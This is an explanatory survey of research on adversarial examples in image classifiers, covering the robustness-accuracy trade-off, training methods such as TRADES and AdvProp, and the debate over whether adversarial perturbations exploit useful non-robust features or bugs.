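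Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a more extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. The best ordinary classifier gets every input right, but an attacker can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, even under attack. Photographs of different classes are usually much further apart than the standard budget, so this example probably applies to few of them.

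Their more useful contribution splits robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unperturbed images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong under some attack within the budget. One wide CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%, which add up to a robust error of 43.4%.

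Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. With $f(x)$ for the network's output on image $x$, it minimises the average of

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

where $x'$ is any image within the budget around $x$. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the network if its output on a perturbed image differs from its output on the original, whether or not either is correct. PGD searches for the $x'$ with the largest difference. It has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because the difference is smallest at $x$ itself and the gradient there is zero.

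The number $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a budget of about 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The more robust a model already is, the more clean accuracy it loses for each further point of robust accuracy. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points and loses 3.5. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy changed by about a quarter of a point across the whole range of settings.

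TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Rice and colleagues later matched its robust accuracy by stopping plain PGD training early, so the lasting advantage of TRADES is probably that developers can choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### Is the loss a shortage of data?

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) argues, more hopefully, that the loss of clean accuracy comes largely from too few training images. With too few, even correctly labelled perturbed images can make a model worse on ordinary ones.

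A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer for an input $(u, v, w)$ is $u + w$, and $w$ is zero for every ordinary input. A program has one training example, (1, 0, 0) with answer 1, and finds the smallest weights that fit it, which are (1, 0, 0). These weights give the right answer for every ordinary input. If we add a perturbed copy, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), whose right answer is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 0.5, 0.5). For the ordinary input (1, 2, 0), the program now outputs 2 instead of 1.

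The added example had the correct answer, and a rule exists that is right for every input, perturbed or not. The program didn't find it because other rules also fit the two examples. Adding one more ordinary example, (0, 1, 0) with answer 0, gives the weights (1, 0, 1), which are exactly right. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no rule is right for every input, perturbed or not.

The remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary network to label a large number of unlabelled images, then trains a new network on both these and the original images. It combines easily with TRADES, whose second term needs no true label. On an unlabelled image, the combined method trains the new network so that its output on the perturbed version matches the output of the ordinary network, which is accurate, on the unperturbed version.

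Later results with generated images support this view. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has record robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the wide network of 2017 with ordinary training. Most of the original 8-point loss is gone, although this comparison slightly overstates the recovery because ordinary training would also do better with the newer, larger network.

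Comparisons between different networks also give mixed results on whether more accurate models are less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 leading ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. Among the four adversarially trained ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues list, the more accurate ones are more robust. A developer who adjusts one network on fixed data faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but a better network or more data can improve both.

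### Gentler perturbations

Some researchers attribute the loss of accuracy on clean images to the attack used in training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that PGD often pushes an image far past the decision boundary, into a region full of images from another class, so the network has to fit two classes in the same place. Friendly adversarial training, the paper's method, stops the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. Early in training, one or two steps are often enough, so the method also saves computation.

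| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that robustness need not compromise accuracy on ordinary images. Friendly training improved on standard adversarial training, but its 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images is still well below what ordinary training achieves. With TRADES, it gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.6 points of robust accuracy, so at least part of the gain came from giving up some robustness. In their tests, clean accuracy also fell as the attack ran for more steps after the first error.

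Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the perturbation. Photographs occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation can move an image along this surface, towards other plausible photographs, or away from it. Yi and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the surface around each CIFAR-10 training image. The perturbations made an average angle of 74° with the surface, so they pointed mostly away from it.

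In each minibatch, their method trains on perturbed versions of the half of the images whose perturbations lie most along the surface, and on unperturbed versions of the rest. They report that this raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness, and that training takes about 1.24 times as long. Leaving any half of the images unperturbed should raise clean accuracy, so the result supports the geometric explanation only if choosing the half this way works better than choosing it at random.

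### AdvProp

In 2020, Xie and colleagues used perturbed images to *raise* clean accuracy on ImageNet. Their method, AdvProp, trains on ordinary and perturbed images together but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each.

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the minibatch average from each internal value and divides by the spread. It also keeps running averages for use after training. Suppose some internal value averages 1 on ordinary images and 3 on perturbed ones. In a minibatch with equal numbers of both, the average is 2, so subtracting it shifts the typical value to −1 for ordinary images and +1 for perturbed ones. Both would be 0 if each kind were normalised separately. The later layers have to process this mixture, and the running averages suit neither kind of image.

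AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for ordinary and perturbed images and shares the network's other weights between them. After training, the network classifies using the normalisation statistics for ordinary images.

AdvProp may succeed because the perturbed images act as extra training data for the shared weights without forcing a single classifier to handle both kinds of image. The part that classifies ordinary images can keep using non-robust features, which adversarial training would make it give up. Two findings of Tsipras and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained on small subsets of the data, especially on MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, as other augmentation does. With the full training sets it lowered clean accuracy, and mixing ordinary images into each minibatch did not prevent that. AdvProp is designed for accuracy rather than defence, so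 its result doesn't show that a single classifier can have the highest clean accuracy and also resist attack.

### Gradients that look like objects

A picture of the pixel gradient shows which parts of an image most affect the loss. Tsipras and colleagues found that these pictures look like random noise for ordinary networks, but that for adversarially trained networks the gradient is strongest along edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice. They only scaled and clipped the values for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to get recognisable pictures from ordinary networks.

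The invented task with one dependable feature suggests why. A linear classifier's gradient is proportional to its weights. The ordinary classifier spreads its weight over 10,000 weak features, so its gradient has no visible structure. The robust classifier puts all its weight on the dependable feature.

The difference is easier to see when the attack has a very large budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, using an ℓ2 budget of 1, then attacked them using PGD with a budget of 40. On an ordinary network, the attack only added noise to the original picture. On a robust network, it produced visible features of another class, and people could often take the result for a picture of that class. Blending the original with the attacked image gave a fairly smooth sequence from one class to the other.

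These pictures are also evidence that the robustness is real. If a network resisted PGD only because its gradients were useless, following them would not turn an image of one animal into an image of another.

Image generators can use such gradients. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, work with a generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps and can also run in reverse, from a real picture to noise. They train a classifier to tell the intermediate images of the two directions apart, then use its gradient to move a half-finished picture closer to the intermediate images that came from real pictures. Adversarial training is one of two techniques they use to keep this gradient "stable and meaningful".

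### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet for a task with far fewer images. They replace its last layer, which produces the class scores, and train either the new layer alone or the whole network on the new images. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained networks can be better starting points for this than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet.

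A plausible reason is that many of the weak patterns that help on ImageNet are specific to its images or classes. Edges, shapes and parts of objects are more likely to be useful for another task. If so, adversarial training discards patterns that may not help on the new task.

### Do robust models see as people do?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust models should be closer to human vision, because people ignore small pixel changes and adversarial training makes a network ignore them too. Reznik and colleagues list several later studies that support this. Images designed to produce a particular response in an adversarially trained network often have a corresponding effect on people and on activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In a 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people mostly agreed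 with the robust one. But when two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable.

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator in their ImageNet experiment to get pictures that people could recognise. A search program adjusted the generator's 130 input numbers until two robust models gave the picture different labels, each with high confidence. The program used only the models' outputs, so misleading gradients could not affect it.

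The four models' agreement with people had to average 50% on these pictures, but one model could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. No model came close to this with real people's choices. The pictures were not simply ambiguous, since the models' agreement with people ranged only from 45.3% to 54.5% even on pictures where all ten raters gave the same answer.

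The models agreed with people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on pictures designed to make other models disagree. Much of their disagreement with people is therefore specific to each model, and a search that targets one model finds the disagreements particular to it. Among the 17 other robust models, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and did not correlate significantly with accuracy under PGD.

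These results are strong evidence that a more robust model need not classify images more as people do. Adversarial training may still help, because every model in the experiment had received it and an ordinary network might have agreed with people even less. Reznik and colleagues reconcile their findings with the earlier ones by explaining that adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures lie outside that range.

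### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ask how many images of any kind a network confidently classifies as a cat. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network assigns more than 90% probability of belonging to that class. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that increases the class probability until that probability passes 90%.

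They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If three directions each have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, then $d = 9/3 = 3$. If one of the three has a variance of 10 instead, $d$ falls to 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation now lies along one line.

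For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the samples for a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. Volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension has ten distinguishable positions, a 10-dimensional set has $10^{10}$ cells and a 3,060-dimensional set has $10^{3060}$.

Such a large set comes close to almost every image, so a small perturbation should be enough to reach it. If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller sets, and they did across 18 networks of varying robustness. The most robust networks' sets still averaged about 250 dimensions, far more than sets of real photographs. For CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, the sets of accepted images had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, even when the description was random letters.

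The measurements may exaggerate this correlation. When robust networks classify test images correctly, their confidence is typically 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network and should make its set smaller. The sampling method also matters. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a tiny change brings the noise above the threshold, the samples will still vary in nearly all of them. The high dimension then mostly reflects how near the set is to random noise, which Salvatore and colleagues present as a separate confirmation.

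The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven. It sets every image that a network classifies as a cat against the photographs in a dataset, but people can recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures too.

The samples are more direct evidence. Those from the ordinary network and from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise to a person. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from classes whose sets had 140 dimensions or fewer. In most of its other classes, the images it classified with high confidence still looked like noise.

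## What does a model learn when perturbed images carry the target label?

A model trained on perturbed images that carry the target label can classify ordinary images fairly well, even though almost all of its training labels look wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues reported this in 2019 and concluded that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. Other researchers have reproduced the result several times, but they disagree about how to explain it.

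### The relabelled training sets

Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 to craft the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps of length 0.1 towards each image's target label, keeping the total perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. One version of the training set used random targets. The other used the next class in the list as the target, so perturbed photographs of cats were labelled as deer.

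They then trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way, starting from random weights, and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They also used restricted ImageNet, a simplified version with nine broad classes from Tsipras and colleagues. The attack budget there was 3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, that budget changes each pixel value by about 2 levels, which is close to the change under the CIFAR-10 budget.

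| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network learned a good deal from both relabelled sets. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of the 203 original classes it includes are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Training on the fixed-shift set doesn't encourage that answer, though, since none of its dog pictures has the label "dog".

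Repeated tuning on the same test images can also inflate a score. To check for this, Ilyas and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for the fixed shift.

A new network trained on the perturbed images does well on ordinary test images, so at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. These results count against one common explanation of adversarial perturbations, which is that they exploit accidents of training. Under that explanation, an attacker changes the crafting model's answers by using patterns that happened to fit its training images but mean nothing on new ones. A new network that learned only those patterns would do badly on ordinary test images.

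### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. How "furry" a picture looks could be a feature, and so could a faint pattern that no person would notice. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful (for some $\rho > 0$) if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho$$

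In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker changes each image in the worst permitted way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma$$

A robust feature meets this condition for some $\gamma > 0$. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful but fails this condition for every $\gamma \geq 0$, so an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

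For example, suppose each image gives two measurements. The first averages 2 in class +1 and −2 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each has the right sign 97.7% of the time and, after scaling, a usefulness of 0.89. In class +1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the first measurement's average from 2 to 1.5, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.67, or the second's from 0.2 to −0.3, which leaves a robust usefulness of −1.34. So the first measurement is a robust feature, and the second is a useful, non-robust one.

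Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first. The best linear classifier for this data weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 20. Ilyas and colleagues studied adversarial training on data of this kind, where each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. They proved that for small budgets, and with a slightly simplified attacker, it learns the correct averages but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with a larger one:

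$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 4$, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights become 1.37 and 0.66. The second measurement's weight drops from ten times that of the first to about half of it.

### Why the fixed shift is the harder test

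With random targets, visible features help the new network little, but they don't mislead it either. With the fixed shift, visible features predict the label very well during training, but a network that learned only to match them to the shifted labels would label every cat in the test set as a deer. It would score close to 0%, well below chance. The 43.7% accuracy with the fixed shift is therefore more impressive than it looks next to the 63.3% for random targets.

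The attack follows the classifier's weights, so it moves the first of the two measurements by only 0.05 and the second by about 0.50. With random targets, images with the new label +1 average 0.05 on the first measurement and 0.50 on the second. With the fixed shift, the images with that label all come from class −1, so they average −1.95 on the first and 0.30 on the second. Both measurements then predict the new label, but a model that relies on the first will get nearly every ordinary image wrong.

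Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network's answers against the shifted labels to measure which kind of feature it had used. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images, the shifted class for 16.2%, and another wrong class for the remaining 40%.

Perturbations crafted with an adversarially trained model gave the opposite result. The new network predicted the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted class for 65.5%. A perturbation of length 0.5 seldom changes a robust model's prediction, so the perturbed images contained few non-robust features of the target class, and the new network had to learn from their visible content. When trained on the random-target set made with the robust model, a network predicted the true class for 25.2% of test images.

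Non-robust features would also explain transfer. If two networks learn similar non-robust features from the same kind of data, an attack that reverses them in one should often work on the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-shift set they had made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations.

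### The robustified set

If networks are vulnerable because the data contains non-robust features, ordinary training should produce a robust network once those features are removed. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the non-robust ones.

They took each training image $x$ and recorded $g(x)$, the activity in the robust network's last layer before the class scores. They then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's activity matched:

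$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

This search took 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and had no perturbation budget. The final image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. It should contain the features of $x$ that the robust network uses. Its other features should be unrelated to the label because they come from the random starting image, though Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee that the search left them unchanged.

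They made a second set in the same way but with an ordinary network as the filter. These images look more like the random starting image than like $x$, so most of their labels look wrong. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
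| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, set filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a network with real resistance to attack. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by no more than 2 points. So neither the network design nor the training procedure makes vulnerability inevitable, and the data must contribute to it.

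The robustified network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the robustified images don't look like ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, a robustified network had 77.3% accuracy on its own training images, 62.5% on test images passed through the same filter, and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

### How a linear model learns from perturbations

A network can learn more from a perturbation too faint to see than from the picture itself. A short calculation shows how this happens for a linear model with two classes.

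Let the crafting model have weights $w$, and let $t$ be the target label, either +1 or −1. The best ℓ2 attack moves every image the same distance along $w$, so the perturbed image is $x' = x + \varepsilon t\, w / \|w\|_2$. Now multiply each perturbed image by its new label and average over the training set. Since $t^2 = 1$, the result is

$$\text{average}(t\,x') = \text{average}(t\,x) + \varepsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

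With random targets, each picture is as likely to count positively as negatively, so the pictures mostly cancel out while the perturbations add up. In CIFAR-10, pixel values differ from their average by roughly 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a picture lies about 14 from the average picture in ℓ2 distance. Averaging 50,000 pictures with random signs reduces this to about $14/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.06. The perturbations contribute 0.5 to the average, about eight times as much. A new model that classifies images by comparing them with this average has therefore more or less copied the crafting model.

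With the fixed shift, $t = -y$, so the original images do not cancel. They contribute the negative of the average of $y\,x$. That average describes the true difference between the classes, so its negative points the wrong way, and the perturbations have to outweigh it.

A real network's perturbations differ from image to image, so this is only a rough guide to the experiments. It does suggest a limit, since the new model copies $w$ whether or not $w$ is any good. If the crafting model's weights depend partly on accidents of its training, the perturbations reflect those accidents too.

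Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, offer a theory of why an ordinary crafting model would rely on non-robust features. For structured data containing both a robust and a non-robust feature, they prove that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust one, while adversarial training strengthens the robust one and suppresses the non-robust one. Their proof doesn't cover relabelled training sets.

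### Is the new model just copying the old one?

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these findings and published six comments, with replies, in August 2019. According to the overview by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two commenters were sceptical at first, but both independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. No attempt at replication failed, and most of the debate was about how to explain the results.

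In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations aren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching about 63% accuracy. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept just the 18,768 it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images got 49.7% of the ordinary test images right.

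In his other example, he trained a network on MNIST digits, then used it to label pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly, or 94.5% when he first adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

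Wallace regards all these cases as distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network even when they are all wrong.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the description but said that it amounts to their own explanation. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this error would learn the same association, which helps on the test set only because frogs do appear more often on green backgrounds. If the old network's errors came from meaningless patterns, copying them would not make the new network accurate.

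I think the reply's logic is right, but Wallace's experiments still matter because they show that accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features. That accuracy can also come from visible features, such as a green background. The evidence for non-robust features has to come from the size of the perturbations and from the fixed shift, where visible features lead to the wrong answer.

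### Perturbations with nothing to learn

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but teach a new one nothing useful. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design, each from different random weights. His attack then lowers two losses at once:

$$L(f, x + \delta, t) + \text{average}_i \, L(f_i, x + \delta, y)$$

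The first term pushes $f$ towards the target label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true label. The attack can therefore use only patterns specific to $f$. It still fooled $f$ on more than 98% of images, but it rarely fooled a newly trained network.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation, using 10 steps and budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 2.5 (ℓ2):

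| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned the visible, shifted classes and almost nothing else. This is a problem for a simple version of Wallace's account, because the labels in this set also match a trained network's predictions on every image where the attack worked, yet the new network did not recover the old one's ability. In terms of the linear calculation, only part of $w$ is shared with other networks, and Nakkiran's attack moves images only along the part that isn't.

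He also gave an example in which the data has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule separates the two classes even if an attacker can change each pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white. After a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

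Engstrom and colleagues conceded that adversarial perturbations can come from such "bugs" and said they had never meant to deny it. They claim that useful non-robust features also exist, so removing every bug would not make networks robust. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link with transfer, since the perturbations that don't transfer are also the ones models learn nothing from.

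They also argued that standard PGD does more than leak a few traces of the target class, because their fixed-shift network followed non-robust features more often than visible ones (43.7% against 16.2%). Nakkiran's network did the same by a narrow margin in his ℓ2 run, but followed the visible features more often in his ℓ∞ run. The preference seems to depend on the attack, although accuracy on the true labels in both of Nakkiran's runs was well above what visible features alone would give.

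### Leakage from robust features

A perturbation may also contain faint traces of robust features. With random targets, the first measurement in the earlier example, which is a robust feature, averaged 0.05 on images with the new label +1, so it very weakly predicts the new label in the correct direction. A network might learn from many such traces without using any non-robust features.

Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear model, which he could prove were robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when trained on the random-target set, and 6.8% when trained on the fixed-shift set. The second result is below chance, as one would expect if robust features in that set point to the wrong class.

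Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than he suggests. The 23.5% is also a minimum, because a robust network has more features than a linear model and might pick up more leakage. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage occurs and said they had designed the fixed-shift set partly to rule it out. The 43.7% from that set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

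### A gap in the definition

In a separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), Goh looked for non-robust features in a linear model that separates trucks from frogs. For a linear feature with weights $a$, robust usefulness has a simple form under an ℓ2 budget:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \text{usefulness} - \varepsilon \, \frac{\|a\|_2}{\text{standard deviation of } a^\top x}$$

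A feature is fragile if its weights are large compared with how much it varies across the data. Goh was looking for features that were both fragile and useful. He first examined the principal directions of the images, ordered from broad patterns to fine detail, but the fine patterns were fragile and not very useful. He could make a feature that was both by adding up many fragile, weakly useful ones, as in the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues.

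He could also make one by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose a third measurement averages 0 in both classes and has a standard deviation of 0.01. He could multiply it by 100 and add it to the first measurement from the earlier example. The mixture still predicts the class, with a usefulness of 0.82, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by changing the third measurement slightly. The mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part.

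Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures can't explain the fixed-shift result, because the attack would change only the useless part. The new network would then associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases, which the definition does not. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the actual data.

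### Superposition as another explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 numbers can store only 500 features if their directions are all at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

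Overlap between features does little harm on ordinary images. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the network filters out any activity below 0.3. One of the others at full strength adds only 0.1, which is filtered out. But an attacker who activates all 100 at only 0.05 strength adds 0.5, and the network responds as if the feature were present. Such an attack combines many faint, unrelated features, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

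Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition relates to adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Making features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time, and found that these fitted adversarially trained networks better. They infer that robust networks have less superposition.

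They explain the relabelling result by proposing that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", from which a new network can learn. Their four lines of evidence do not include a relabelling experiment, so this explanation is still a conjecture. It also doesn't clearly contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because useful features that interfere with one another could well be non-robust features in the formal sense. The accounts differ more over the remedy, since a network with enough room to avoid superposition might keep its useful features and still resist attack.

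### Separating features from bugs

The *Distill* exchange showed that both useful features and bugs can produce adversarial perturbations, but not how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to measure this. It trains four more networks with the same design as the attacked one, starting from different random weights. A perturbation that greatly changes the average output of those four has probably altered a feature of the data, while one that leaves it unchanged exploits a bug in the attacked network.

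The score is 0 when the four networks' answer doesn't change, and 1 when it changes as much as it would between two ordinary images of the two classes. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.1, and so count as bugs:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
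| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, most successful attacks with a tiny budget exploit bugs, while nearly all attacks at the standard 8/255 alter features. Adversarial training protects against both, so each kind of attack needs a larger budget. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work when changed slightly, reduced bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

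The paper also reproduced the relabelling experiment, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed shift. With Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. A random crop, flip, small rotation or colour change also undid about 86% of these perturbations, returning the attacked network to the true class, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD perturbations kept their effect.

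The score counts anything the five networks have in common as a feature of the data. This is a weakness because the networks share a design and a training method, and any flaw these cause in all five would also count as a feature. The relabelling results reduce this concern, because a shared flaw would not help a new network classify ordinary images.

The same paper applied its score to the robustified set. A network trained on its version of that set kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. At 8/255, fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks scored as bugs, which counts against an earlier explanation that robust features alone do not protect a network from bugs. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to lack them. Using this network as the filter for another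 set produced images like those from an ordinary network's filter. Filtering the images evidently does not control how a new network will process them.

### Biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, but in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. They used 100-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and perturbed only images that the crafting model classified correctly. They averaged accuracy over classes so that common classes would not dominate the scores.

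The new networks did better than guessing on all five datasets. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy could be due to leakage from robust features of the kind Goh measured.

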